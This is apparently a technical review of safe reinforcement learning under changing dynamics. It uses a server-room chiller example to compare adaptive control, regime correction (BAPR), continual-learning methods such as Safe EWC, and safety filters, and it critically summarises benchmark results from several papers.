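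In the room, the policy could output a cooling level v, and a lower controller could send the chiller the command u = m·v, with the multiplier m starting at 1. The reference model is the healthy room, in which v changes the temperature by 1.0 − 2.0·v. Each minute, the controller adds the prediction error to m. After k falls to 1.2, m rises to 1.57 within two minutes and continues toward 1.67. Without noise, the room peaks at about 24.5 °C. Together, the policy and weak chiller then behave like the healthy room.

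This works only if some setting can restore the reference behaviour, a condition control engineers call the *matching assumption*. At k = 0.8, the multiplier would have to be 2.5, so the controller would need u = 1.25 to hold 24 °C, but the unit cannot go above 1.

Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, test the combination on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They train a policy with SAC, freeze it, and then halve the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might do. The frozen policy's reward falls sharply. The policy outputs joint torques, which are wrong for the looser joints, although the robot should still move its legs in the same way.

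They therefore train another SAC policy to output target angles instead of torques, and let a simple controller convert the targets into torques. If θ is a joint's angle and r its target, the torque command is

k_r·r + k_θ·θ + k_v·(speed of the joint).

In an idealised joint with natural frequency ω and damping ζ, this gives

acceleration + (2ζω − k_v)·speed + (ω² − k_θ)·θ = k_r·r.

Before the change, k_v is zero, so the total damping is 2ζω. When ζ halves, setting k_v to −ω times the original ζ restores the original total exactly. After the change, the two-layer design did only slightly better than the original policy when k_v was fixed at zero, but with adaptation it recovered enough for the frozen policy to control the robot effectively again.

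The adaptive controller needed little new information because its designers already knew what would change. They adapted only k_v, in very small increments, and fitted the reference model to 200,000 steps of healthy operation. Model-reference control is proven to shrink the tracking error over time in suitable linear systems, but the proof doesn't limit how large the error gets first. A running robot is far from linear because its feet strike the ground. Vernade and colleagues had to modify the adaptation rule to make it work, and they acknowledge that their version loses the theoretical guarantees.

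### One policy, corrected for each known regime

The October 2026 version of BAPR describes a different method from the May version. It deals with one kind of change, in which the connection between commands and motors switches among a known list of transforms. In the HalfCheetah tests, each of four regimes reverses three of the six motors, and the controller receives no signal indicating which regime is active.

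BAPR uses a single *canonical policy*, whose final training takes place in one reference regime. After each step, five neural networks known as an *inverse-dynamics ensemble* use the robot's movement to estimate what signal its motors must have received. BAPR compares this estimate with the signal that each listed transform would have produced from the last command. It then updates a probability for each regime, assuming a 1-in-500 chance of a switch at each step. For the next action, it takes the most probable regime and corrects the canonical action q:

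a = G_est⁻¹ · G_ref · q.

Here G_ref is the transform of the reference regime and G_est that of the estimated regime. Suppose a robot has two motors, neither reversed in the reference regime, and the canonical action is (0.6, −0.2). If the first motor is then reversed and BAPR estimates the regime correctly, it sends (−0.6, −0.2). The motors receive (0.6, −0.2), so the robot moves exactly as it would in the reference regime. Until BAPR recognises the switch, the first motor receives −0.6 instead of 0.6, an error of twice the intended signal.

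Zhang and Zheng tested BAPR on HalfCheetah with ten policy seeds (independent training runs). Each test episode lasted 1,000 steps, with a regime switch every 250 steps. They also tested it on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that moves its tip to a target, with five seeds and a switch every 50 steps. In one version of Reacher, the regimes reverse motors. In another, some regimes also send each command to the other motor. The table gives average total rewards. Reacher's scores are negative, so scores closer to zero are better.

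| Method | HalfCheetah, reversed motors | Reacher, reversed motors | Reacher, swapped motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with the true regime | 3,422 | −4.5 | −5.0 |
| BAPR | 3,297 | −6.8 | −6.4 |
| SAC with BAPR's regime probabilities as input | not in this test | −14.4 | −11.1 |
| SAC without regime information | 2,287 | −27.1 | −25.8 |
| ESCP | 2,046 | not in this test | not in this test |
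| Canonical policy without correction | 340 | not listed | not listed |

On HalfCheetah, BAPR's average reward was 44% higher than SAC's, with a 95% confidence interval of 392 to 1,628 for the difference in reward. ESCP, which infers context but applies no explicit correction, did no better than SAC. This doesn't contradict ESCP's earlier results, because reversing a motor is a very different change from altering mass or friction.

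The HalfCheetah study nevertheless failed a composite test that Zhang and Zheng had registered in advance. BAPR had to beat each competing method in at least eight of the ten seeds and in 24 of the 30 combinations of seed and test sequence. It beat SAC in seven seeds and 23 combinations. Correction with the true regime also had to beat SAC by at least 10% in eight seeds, but did so in seven. In the three seeds where BAPR lost, even perfect knowledge of the regime would have given little or no advantage over SAC, so the main weakness was the canonical policy. In a follow-up with five new seeds and matching software versions, BAPR beat SAC in all five, by 3,612 to 2,006 on average. The evidence supports a large average gain but not a consistent one.

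BAPR identified the regime correctly on 98.55% of HalfCheetah steps, and the median delay before its first correct estimate was three steps. Most of the errors came just after a switch. BAPR was wrong on 99.8% of first steps after a switch and on 46.8% of the first eight steps combined, which is an average of 3.7 errors per switch, or about 11 per episode. At 98.55% accuracy, a 1,000-step episode has 14 or 15 errors on average, so about three-quarters of them fall within just 24 steps, eight after each switch.

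BAPR recognized new regimes more slowly in the Reacher test with swapped motors. It identified them after 223 of 225 switches, with a median delay in those cases of 12 steps, nearly a quarter of the time before the next switch. In all five seeds, BAPR still beat the policy that received the same kind of regime probabilities as input. That advantage may not carry over to other robots, since a similar comparison on HalfCheetah was inconclusive.

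Better identification did not always raise the reward either, since a wrong estimate matters little when the affected motor is barely used. In the version with reversed motors, combining evidence over time raised identification accuracy from 51% to 81%, but the reward was no higher than with estimates from the latest step alone.

These scores measure reward, not time outside a safe operating band. Episodes on HalfCheetah and Reacher also couldn't end because of a fall. On Ant, a four-legged robot that can fall, correction with the true regime scored 4,511, compared with 2,589 for SAC. Yet only one of three seeds completed the tests without an early termination, so even perfect knowledge of the regime wasn't enough to keep the robot safe. Zhang and Zheng therefore make no claim for BAPR on Ant.

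BAPR also depends on information that an operator may not have. Its designers must know every transform in advance and be able to undo each one within the actuators' limits. The HalfCheetah estimator trained on 178,000 transitions labelled by regime, in addition to the policy's training data. When Zhang and Zheng substituted three estimators trained with a different recipe, the average reward fell to between 2,703 and 2,773, compared with 3,298 when the same policies were given the true regime. After 23 to 32 of 405 switches, these estimators never identified the new regime. They lost less than 2% of the reward in tests without switches, so nearly all the loss was due to regime changes.

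### Faults outside the list

A policy prepared for listed changes can sometimes handle an unlisted one. In another UP-OSI experiment, a cart swings up a pole with a weight on the end. Training covered poles up to 0.8 m long and weights up to 1.0 kg. In tests that went up to 1.4 m and 1.9 kg, the system still worked on a wide range of longer poles and heavier weights, and it did much better there than the same policy with the true values as input. Yu and colleagues suggest the estimator may have learned to switch between known behaviours by varying its output. They leave open whether the system could handle changes in properties that were never part of its input.

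The RMA robot's outdoor trials included vegetation, sinking ground and stairs, none of which were in its training. Kumar and colleagues report no failures on sand, mud or tall grass, and success rates of 70% going down stairs and 80% on piles of cement or pebbles. These results show that the policy can handle some new terrain, but the 30% failure rate on stairs would be unacceptable for a hard limit. Kumar and colleagues say that training should cover the situations the robot will meet.

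The room example shows why only some unlisted changes are harmless. The formula that estimates k handled a higher heat load correctly, although it treated the extra heat as a change in the chiller. If the heat load is normal but the thermometer drifts upwards by 0.4 °C a minute, the readings follow the same pattern, so the policy again raises u to 0.7. The reading returns to 24 °C, but the room keeps cooling and leaves the band after about 15 minutes. The original policy with a gain of 0.1 would have taken about 20 minutes. The adaptive policy does worse because the estimate makes it respond more strongly to the false readings.

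A method that must choose from a fixed list can also mistake a fault for one that needs the opposite correction. Suppose a BAPR-like controller for the room has only two regimes on its list, a normal valve and a reversed one, and chooses between them using the latest minute of data. The chiller then weakens to k = 1.2, which is not on the list. In the second minute the policy sets u = 0.54, and the room warms by 0.35 °C. A normal valve should have cooled it by 0.08 °C and a reversed one should have warmed it by 0.08 °C, so the controller selects the reversed valve. It changes the next command from 0.58 to 0.42, which weakens the cooling further. The controller keeps switching between the two regimes, and the room leaves the band in the ninth minute. Without any correction, the policy would have kept the room inside the band until the nineteenth minute.

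A safety margin doesn't depend on identifying the fault. Holding the room at 22 °C gives the controller more time to respond to anything that warms it, even something the designer didn't anticipate. But it leaves a smaller margin on the cold side. If the thermometer reads 5 °C too high, a room held at a reading of 22 °C is actually at 17 °C, below the band, while one held at a reading of 24 °C is at 19 °C.

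Designers can also check whether any listed explanation fits the data. In seven of the first eight minutes of the valve mix-up, both explanations miss the temperature change by more than 0.2 °C. A persistent mismatch like this suggests that the fault is not on the list. The controller can then stop applying corrections and hand over to a fallback controller.

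## What happens to safety when the policy keeps learning after a change?

A policy that keeps learning can, in principle, adjust to faults that nobody listed. The straight-line policy for the server room can be written as

u = b + 0.1·(T − 24), with b = 0.5.

After k falls to 1.2, this policy lets the room settle at 27.3 °C. Further training could raise b to 0.833, which would bring the room back to 24 °C. But training can also push the temperature out of the band, both before b reaches 0.833 and afterwards.

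A learning algorithm has to try different values of b to find out that a higher one works better, and some of the values it tries will be lower. With b = 0.4, the temperature in the weakened room approaches 28.3 °C. At first, most of the algorithm's data also come from before the chiller weakened. If it estimates k by averaging 1,000 minutes from the healthy room and ten from the weakened one, it gets 1.99, which gives it almost no reason to cool harder.

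Further training can also erase what the policy learned earlier. Suppose b does reach 0.833 and a technician then repairs the chiller. The room settles at 20.7 °C, colder than it needs to be, so training lowers b back to 0.5 to save electricity. When the chiller next weakens, the room passes 27 °C in the 19th minute, as it did the first time.

### Protecting important weights

Researchers have often studied safety and forgetting separately. Tomashevskiy, for instance, leaves catastrophic forgetting out of his review of safe learning in changing environments. Researchers who study forgetting describe an underlying conflict between *stability*, a network's ability to retain what it has learned, and *plasticity*, its ability to learn something new.

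*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) favours stability by making it costly to change weights that mattered earlier. After training on task A, the algorithm stores the network's weights θ*. When it trains on task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²,

where the sum runs over all weights. L_B is the ordinary training loss on task B, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i is the importance of weight i:

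F_i ≈ average of ( ∂ log p(action | observation) / ∂θ_i )²

over a sample of data from task A. It is large if a small change in the weight would strongly alter the probabilities of the old policy's actions. A weight with F_i near zero can change freely.

In the room, b is the only weight that needs to change. If training on the repaired chiller pulls b towards 0.5 and the penalty pulls it equally hard towards 0.833, b ends up at 0.667. The healthy room then settles at 22.3 °C, and a weakened one would settle at 25.7 °C. Both temperatures are in the band, so the next fault does no harm even before any new learning. Such a compromise isn't always available. For example, a policy halfway between those for a normal and a reversed valve ignores the temperature.

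EWC also has to be told when one task ends, because it stores the weights at that point. After an unannounced fault, training on the weakened chiller may have altered the weights before any detector raises an alarm, so an operator would need regular backups of them. In the basic version, each further task adds another penalty, and the network gradually becomes less able to learn.

For safety, the main weakness is that F_i measures influence on actions, whether or not those actions were safe. EWC preserves a habit of breaking the speed limit as faithfully as a habit of keeping to it. Coursey and colleagues test two remedies. Safe EWC subtracts a penalty from the reward, so that the policy trains on

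r − β·c, with β = 5.

Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) does not change the reward. It divides each data point's contribution to the Fisher information F_i by 1 + c, where c is the data point's cost, so weights linked to high-cost actions are freer to change.

### Damaged robots with a speed limit

Coursey and colleagues compare these methods with others on three simulated benchmarks. The first is HalfCheetah, the damaged running robot described earlier, with its speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second. The second is Ant, a four-legged robot that loses both front legs or both back legs on the same million-step schedule and has a speed limit of 2.6222 metres per second. In the third, Safe Continual World, a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, spending two million steps on each task, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost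 at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees.

Algorithms that need to know about each change are told when it happens. Safety is a soft constraint, so violations count against a method but don't end the run. The table gives averages for HalfCheetah over five training runs and all three states of the robot. Forgetting is the reward lost between leaving a task and returning to it, as a fraction of the reward gained in training. Total cost is the cost accumulated during training, per visit to a task.

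| Method | How it works | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | maximises reward only | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | restricts each update to keep predicted cost within a budget | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| PPO-Lag | PPO with a weight on cost that rises while cost is over budget | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 |
| CPPO-PID | PPO-Lag with a feedback controller that sets the weight | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
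| PPO+EWC | PPO with the EWC penalty | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Experience replay | PPO with half of each training batch taken from stored data | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | PPO+EWC with cost subtracted from the reward | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| CF-EWC | PPO+EWC with importance reduced for costly actions | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |

PPO earned the most reward but had nearly 19 times the cost of Safe EWC. CPO kept costs low but lost 59% of its gains on a task by the time it returned to it. Safe EWC had the lowest average cost and the second-lowest forgetting, but earned 22% less reward than PPO. Its cost advantage over CPO is uncertain because the standard deviation of its cost was 452, which is larger than the average.

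The penalty of 5 works well here because the reward at each step is roughly the robot's speed in metres per second. A step at 3.3 metres per second gains at most 3.3 points and loses 5. Breaking the limit would increase the net reward only above about 8.2 metres per second.

Experience replay looks safe because it learned so poorly that the robot moved too slowly to exceed the speed limit. It had also learned little that it could forget. The test is weak evidence about replay in general, because Coursey and colleagues combined it with PPO, which is designed to learn from fresh data, and omitted part of the replay method that inspired theirs. On the other two benchmarks, replay ran out of memory.

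The speed limit also makes the robot least safe when it is intact. PPO's cost averaged about 20,000 with both legs, 1,196 without the back leg and 903 without the front leg. CPO's cost without the front leg was 39, well below Safe EWC's 359, so Safe EWC's overall advantage came from the other two conditions. In a server room, inaction is unsafe, so methods that look safe on this benchmark because they act less could fail quickly there.

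The cost totals are also hard to convert into time over the limit. On the intact robot, PPO finished with a reward of 3,892 per episode. With the standard 1,000 steps per episode, that implies an average speed of at least 3.9 metres per second, so the robot must have been over the limit on far more than 20,000 of a million steps. The totals are probably sums of logged averages rather than of single steps, but they can still be used to compare methods.

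### Violations that return with an old task

The results on Ant support Safe EWC more clearly, while those for the robot arm show what its caution can cost.

| Method | Ant: final reward | Ant: total cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,282 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 2,709 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 2,676 | 1,010 | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 2,689 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
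| PPO+EWC | 3,645 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 2,690 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 3,740 | 11,209 | 79% | 126,259 |

On Ant, Safe EWC matched CPPO-PID's reward with 61% less safety cost, and the results varied little between runs. Forgetting was low for every method except CPO, mainly because the robots were still improving late in training and often did better when they returned to a task than when they had left it.

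With the arm, CPO shows that a policy can forget safety as well as skill. Its cost jumped when the task first switched from the faucet to the button. It jumped again when the button task returned, although the arm had already practised that task for two million steps and the rule about the mug had never changed. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes.

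Safe EWC had no such jumps, but it succeeded in only 14% of attempts (39% with the button, 3% with the faucet and none with the drawer). An arm that rarely gets near its goal may have fewer chances to knock over a mug. The low success rate is likely due in part to the size of the penalty. A mug lying flat has a safety cost of 90 at every step, so the same β of 5 takes 450 points from the reward, compared with 5 points for a speeding robot.

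Over the whole button task, CPO was safer on average than Safe EWC, with a cost of 8,388 against 42,172, and it succeeded every time. Both costs varied widely between runs, and CPO was still unsafe just after a switch.

It is also unclear how much EWC contributes to Safe EWC. Adding EWC to PPO left forgetting on HalfCheetah at 0.242 and raised the cost on Ant. Cost fell sharply only when the reward included the penalty. The experiments don't include PPO with the penalty but without EWC, so the penalty may account for most of the benefit. An earlier paper from the same group, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025), introduced Safe EWC and reported similar advantages over CPO and PPO+EWC on the two damaged robots.

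CF-EWC's high costs suggest that allowing training to change the weights behind unsafe actions doesn't make a policy safe. Nothing in that training discourages the policy from repeating those actions.

### A cost penalty with no gradient

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding β times the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. This change raised the total cost on HalfCheetah from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the cost term was too weak relative to the other loss terms. But every published figure for this version, including the standard deviations, is identical to the figure for PPO+EWC, which has no cost penalty. Even a weak penalty should have changed training slightly, so five runs would be unlikely to produce exactly the same figures.

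A more likely explanation is that the added term had no effect on the policy. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. The simulator returns the cost of each step as a number. Once the algorithm has recorded that number, it stays the same whatever happens to the weights, so

∂(β·C) / ∂θ = 0.

The weights then change exactly as they would without the term, just as adding the same fee to every option doesn't change which is cheapest.

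The reward is also a recorded number, but it affects the weights through the policy's action probabilities. PPO uses the rewards to estimate how much better each action turned out than expected, then multiplies this estimate by the ratio of the action's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the old one. This ratio depends on the weights, so the product has a gradient. A cost subtracted from the reward affects the weights in the same way. PPO-Lag, whose total cost was 831, puts cost in the loss but multiplies it by this ratio. If this explanation is right, the experiment compares a working penalty with no penalty, so it can't show whether the penalty works better in the reward or in the loss.

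### Keeping a proven level of safety

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve themselves, concludes that a policy can keep its task performance but lose its safety. It also describes a more encouraging result from Josifovski and co-workers (2025), who trained a robot policy across varied simulations, then let it adapt with a safe learning algorithm and a penalty on changes to important weights. The policy adapted with less forgetting, and average costs stayed under control in the conditions tested.

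A penalty discourages harmful changes to the weights but doesn't rule them out. *SafeAdapt* (2026) instead computes a region of weights around a safe policy before any new learning begins. Every policy in this region is provably safe on the original task. If an update would take the weights outside the region, the algorithm moves them back inside.

In the server room, one such region is b from 0.2 to 1.1. With a gain of 0.1 and a healthy chiller, a room that starts at 24 °C stays in the band for any b in this region. The region includes 0.833, so the policy can learn to handle the weak chiller without ever becoming unsafe for the healthy one. But it also includes 0.3, which takes the room to 29.3 °C when the chiller is weak, so staying in the region guarantees safety only under the original regime.

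*SafeAdapt* tests the method in two small grid worlds. Of the methods compared, only this one kept perfect safety on the original task, while policies trained with EWC or unrestricted learning could lose their safe behaviour. In larger grids, keeping the policy inside the region appeared to limit how well it learned the new task.

### Training only on recent data

The estimate of 1.99 for the chiller's strength is wrong by 0.79, yet it looks precise. With sensor noise of 0.2 °C, its standard error is only about 0.01, because the calculation assumes that the chiller did not change during the 1,010 minutes of data.

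Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* for algorithms that plan with a learned model of the dynamics. They bound the model's error by the sum of two terms. The first is ordinary statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more data. The second grows with how much the dynamics change across the data, and standard measures of uncertainty omit it.

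They therefore limit how much old data the algorithm uses. One version empties its data store every p episodes, and another always keeps only the latest p. In both cases, regret over N episodes is at most of order

N/√p + p^(3/2)·P,

where P is the variation budget and the formula omits factors that grow slowly for common models. A short memory leaves too little data to learn from, and a long one keeps too much outdated data. The best p is proportional to √(N/P), so four times as much change calls for a memory half as long. The user has to choose p in advance.

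In the main simulations, the motors of pendulums and walking robots gradually lost 70–80% of their strength. All methods performed about equally while the motors were at full strength, but once the decline began, a baseline that trained on all its data accumulated much more regret. Iten and colleagues also taught a radio-controlled car to park with a fast, sliding turn, gradually reducing its maximum throttle from the 14th episode onward. After 30 episodes, the version that emptied its data store could still park the car, while the baseline could not.

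The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of old data, because the neural-network versions also move their weights 20% of the way towards fresh random values at set intervals, while the baseline had no forgetting mechanism. Iten and colleagues found that the size of this weight change strongly affects performance.

The results are also limited as evidence about safety because they measure reward and regret but don't count violations. All versions of the algorithm add a bonus for actions whose effects the model predicts poorly. In a server room, this would encourage cooling settings with unknown effects, which are most numerous just after the algorithm has discarded its data. The experiments cover only gradual decline, and Iten and colleagues leave abrupt and recurring changes to future work.

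### Exploring more after a change

Another way to speed up learning is to explore more when conditions change. Many algorithms add a bonus to the reward, equal to λ times the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how random its actions are. A high λ helps the policy find a new solution after a change but wastes reward when nothing has changed. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, express this trade-off as a loss at each step of

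C₁·ξ/λ + C₂·λ,

where ξ is how far the best policy has just moved, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The loss is smallest at

λ = √( C₁·ξ / C₂ ),

so a change four times as large calls for twice as much weight on exploration.

An algorithm can't observe ξ, so the method, called Adaptive Entropy Scheduling (AES), uses prediction errors as a substitute. The algorithm already predicts the total reward that will follow each state, and one step later it can compare that prediction with a better-informed one. AES takes the 90th percentile of these errors in each batch of data, smooths it, and raises λ when the smoothed value increases.

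Wang and colleagues added AES to four learning algorithms and tested them on 12 simulated tasks with sudden, gradual, periodic and mixed changes. For sudden changes, they measured the share of all training steps the policy took to regain its earlier reward. On average, AES cut this share from 14.0% to 7.7% for SAC and from 12.1% to 8.4% for PPO. The other two algorithms improved by 38% and 45%.

Faster recovery didn't always come with a smaller loss of reward. With PPO on five standard walking and running tasks, sudden changes reduced reward by 27% with AES and 25% without it. SAC earned 24% more reward with AES than without it on those tasks even when nothing changed, so some of the advantage of AES may come from better-tuned exploration in general.

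These recovery times are much longer than the time available to respond to a fault. In a training run of a million steps, 7.7% is 77,000 steps, which would take about 53 days at the server room's rate of one decision a minute. The weakened chiller leaves 7.5 minutes to act if nothing else responds.

Exploration also uses up some of the safety margin when a fault has already reduced it. If k falls to 1.4, the policy with a gain of 0.1 lets the room settle at 26.1 °C, which is still in the band. If the algorithm then explores by adding independent random noise to u each minute, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the room is above 27 °C about 0.1% of the time. Doubling the noise to 0.2 raises this to about 7%. The main results in *Tracking Drift* cover only reward, so they wouldn't show this increase.

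A switch to Fahrenheit would also raise the prediction errors, so the policy's actions would become more random even though the chiller works normally.

### When an old regime comes back

Discarding old data works well if a change is permanent, but it loses useful data if the old regime returns. For example, a controller that keeps only three months of data has no data from the previous summer when a new one begins. EWC instead protects what the network learned in every earlier regime, including those that will never return, which makes new learning harder.

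A controller can avoid much of this conflict by storing old knowledge without using it to train the current model. Suppose the room's controller has saved two estimates of k, 2.0 for the healthy chiller and 1.2 for the weakened one. With the weak chiller, the room stays at 24 °C while the policy holds u at 0.833. If a technician repairs the chiller, the room should cool by 0.67 °C in the next minute. With noise of 0.2 °C, the controller can choose the right estimate from a single reading about 95% of the time.

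The stored estimates can also be wrong. A repaired chiller may have a strength of 1.7 instead of 2.0, so the controller has to learn a new estimate. Some live computer systems extend the idea of storing estimates by keeping a separate expert policy for each regime, so that training in one regime doesn't overwrite the policy for another.

Some systems don't need a special mechanism to prevent forgetting. On HalfCheetah, CPPO-PID has none, yet it forgot no more than PPO+EWC and had a far lower safety cost. Coursey and colleagues suggest that when dynamics change gradually, adapting an ordinary safe learning method may be preferable to using one designed to prevent forgetting, which requires more computation. After an abrupt fault, even a controller that remembers how to handle the new regime can choose a bad action before it recognises that regime, and preventing this requires a separate check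 on each action.

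## What can hold the system within limits while the policy is wrong?

A *safety filter* can stop a wrong action before it reaches the machine. It checks each action the policy outputs, passes acceptable ones unchanged and replaces the rest, usually with the closest acceptable action. After a fault, this works only if the filter still classifies actions correctly.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a perfect safety filter. It starts from the largest set of states in which some choice of actions can keep the system safe forever, and it overrides an action only if the action could take the system out of this set. In the healthy server room, the set is the whole band, because u = 0.5 holds any temperature. A fault can change which actions are safe without changing which temperatures are safe. After k falls to 1.2, the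 set is still the whole band, but at 27 °C the filter must require at least u = 0.83 instead of 0.5. At k = 0.8, the set is empty.

### A limit on how fast the margin can shrink

Many practical filters use a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive inside the allowed set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the room's upper limit, h = 27 − T, the number of degrees left. The filter accepts an action only if

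h(next) ≥ (1 − α)·h(now),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. A room that starts in the band then stays there, because at least a fixed share of the margin survives each minute. A second function, T − 18, does the same job for the lower limit.

Suppose a policy that has learned to save electricity outputs u = 0.2 at 26 °C. The margin is 1 °C, and α = 0.2 requires at least 0.8 °C of it to remain a minute later, so the room may warm by at most 0.2 °C. A filter whose model uses k = 2.0 calculates that staying within that amount requires u ≥ 0.4, so it raises the setting to 0.4.

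If k has fallen to 1.2, the room warms by 0.52 °C in that minute instead of the permitted 0.2 °C. A filter built for any k of at least 1.2 would have required u ≥ 0.67, which would have kept the warming to 0.2 °C in the worst case. The table compares the two filters. Its last column assumes a policy that always proposes too little cooling, so the room gets exactly the filter's minimum.

| k assumed by the filter | Minimum u at 26 °C | True k | Change in the next minute | Temperature where the room settles |
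|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.40 | 2.0 | +0.20 °C | 27.0 °C |
| 2.0 | 0.40 | 1.2 | +0.52 °C | 30.3 °C |
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 2.0 | −0.33 °C | 25.0 °C |
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 1.2 | +0.20 °C | 27.0 °C |

The outdated filter still limits the temperature rise. A policy that held u = 0.2 would otherwise warm the weakened room by 0.76 °C a minute indefinitely. With the filter, a room at 26 °C leaves the band in the third minute and levels off at 30.3 °C. But the filter's guarantee no longer holds, and its own calculation doesn't show this unless someone compares the predicted temperature with the next reading.

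Even in a healthy room, the cautious filter keeps the temperature from settling above 25 °C, although operators often want to run at 26 °C. A filter could avoid this by estimating k from recent readings and loosening its restrictions when the chiller is healthy. But it would then be using k = 2.0 when a fault struck, without the protection of the cautious value.

With the outdated filter, a smaller α keeps the weakened room within the band for longer but lets it settle at a higher temperature. Starting from 24 °C, the room leaves the band in the sixth minute if α = 0.2 and in the fourth if α = 1. Once the room is too warm, α = 0.2 requires only a fifth of the excess to disappear each minute, so the temperature settles as high as 30.3 °C. With α = 1, the filter is meant to remove all of the excess within one minute, and the room settles at 27.7 °C. A designer can combine the two advantages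 by using a small α inside the band and a large one outside it.

### Looking further than the next step

A state can be within the limits even though the system can no longer avoid leaving them. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, gives the example of a drone that flies straight because its next position is clear, then hits a tree because it can no longer turn in time. The server room has such states if the compressor needs three minutes to deliver any cooling. A room at 25 °C with the cooling off will then reach 28 °C whatever the controller does. A barrier function is sound only if it excludes these irrecoverable states as well as the unsafe ones. With this delay, h would have to subtract the warming that the controller can no longer prevent.

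In *predictive control*, the controller uses a model at each step to simulate several steps ahead, looks for a sequence of actions that respects the limits throughout, and applies the first action. A predictive safety filter uses the same planning only to check whether some sequence of actions could keep the system within limits after the policy's proposed action.

Since the model is never exact, designers tighten the limits in the plan. Suppose the model uses k = 2.0 and the true value may be as low as 1.2. At u = 0.5, the prediction can then be wrong by 0.4 °C after one minute and 2 °C after five. To be sure of staying below 27 °C, a fixed plan has to aim for at most 26.6 °C after one minute and 25 °C after five. A margin of this size protects against the fault before anyone detects it, but it restricts the controller all year.

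*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* tries to avoid that drawback by making the margin proportional to *surprise*, a measure of how improbable the latest observation was under the model. The controller also updates its model faster when surprise is high, up to a cap on how far the model can move in one step. In the main test, the dynamics of a simulated system with two state variables switch abruptly at step 300. Surprise jumps and tracking worsens, but tracking recovers as the model updates, and both states stay within their limits. A predictive controller with a fixed model has a lasting tracking error, and one with a fixed safety margin stays within the limits but remains conservative.

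The margin grows only after a surprising observation, so it can't protect the first step. If a controller with almost no margin is holding the room at 26.9 °C when k drops to 1.2, the next reading is 27.3 °C. The safety proof rules out this case by assuming that the prediction error stays bounded and the margin always covers it. It also assumes that a safe plan exists at the start and that every plan ends in a region where a known control law can keep the system within limits. A fault can break any of these assumptions. The proof also assumes that surprise is never negative, but with noise as small as in the simulation, an accurate model would give clearly negative values. Unless the software rescales them, the formula would loosen the limits in normal operation.

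Staying within the limits is also easy in this test. The controlled variable has to follow a wave between −1 and 1, while its limits are −3 and 3. The system settles by itself in both regimes, and its linear part settles faster after the switch. The test shows that the controller can recover its tracking after an abrupt change, but it hardly tests whether the controller can keep the variable within its limits when a change pushes the variable toward them.

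### Staying close to the training data

A filter can also protect the policy from unfamiliar states, where its output is unreliable. A simple version blocks actions that are rare in the training data, but it can still let the system drift to a point from which every continuation is rare. *Lyapunov density models*, which Kang describes, apply the idea of irrecoverable states to this problem. They give each state s and action a the value

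G(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) },

where P is how common the pair is in the data, s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. G is low only if the data cover this step and at least one way of continuing. The controller may then take only actions with G below a chosen cut-off. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, too loose a cut-off let it fall over and too strict a one made it stand still.

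Kang points out that a learned density model can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, which weakens the guarantee. The model also cannot detect a change in dynamics when the state and action are familiar. If the data from the healthy room include many minutes at 26 °C with u = 0.4, the model still rates this pair as familiar after the chiller weakens, even though the same action now has a different effect.

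### Limits that follow the context

If a filter fails because its assumptions are out of date, one remedy is to update them. LILAC+, the method in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, does this for a simulated car merging onto a motorway. It estimates the current context, which consists of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise, and forecasts the next contexts. When it forecasts denser or more aggressive traffic, it requires larger gaps and longer times to collision. It tightens these limits further when the adjustment-speed ratio rises above 1.

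It also turns a safety budget into a limit for each step by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left, and lowers that limit when predicted risk is high. In the server room, a budget of 30 degree-minutes over 1,000 minutes would become a limit of 0.03 °C above the band in any one minute. This rules out the ten-minute excursion described earlier, which met the overall budget because its readings, between 1 and 5 °C above the band, added up to 30 degree-minutes.

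Under strong changes in traffic, LILAC+ averaged 1.55 violations, compared with 4.76 for fixed constraints and 165 for an agent with none. The rewards were 110, 119 and 178, respectively. Most of the improvement came from having any constraint at all, which removed 97% of the violations and lowered the reward by a third. Adapting the constraints removed two-thirds of the remaining violations and lowered the reward by another 8%. The car with fixed constraints kept more distance from other vehicles on average than the one with LILAC+ but had more violations, so the adaptive limits seem to have made the car more cautious in the situations that required it.

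These results cover 30 runs from ten random seeds, but the context detector reads the active traffic context directly from the simulator. This is like giving the room's filter the new value of k in the minute the chiller fails. The figure of 1.55 violations therefore doesn't include any caused by detecting a change late or mistaking it for another, and those errors matter most just after an unannounced fault.

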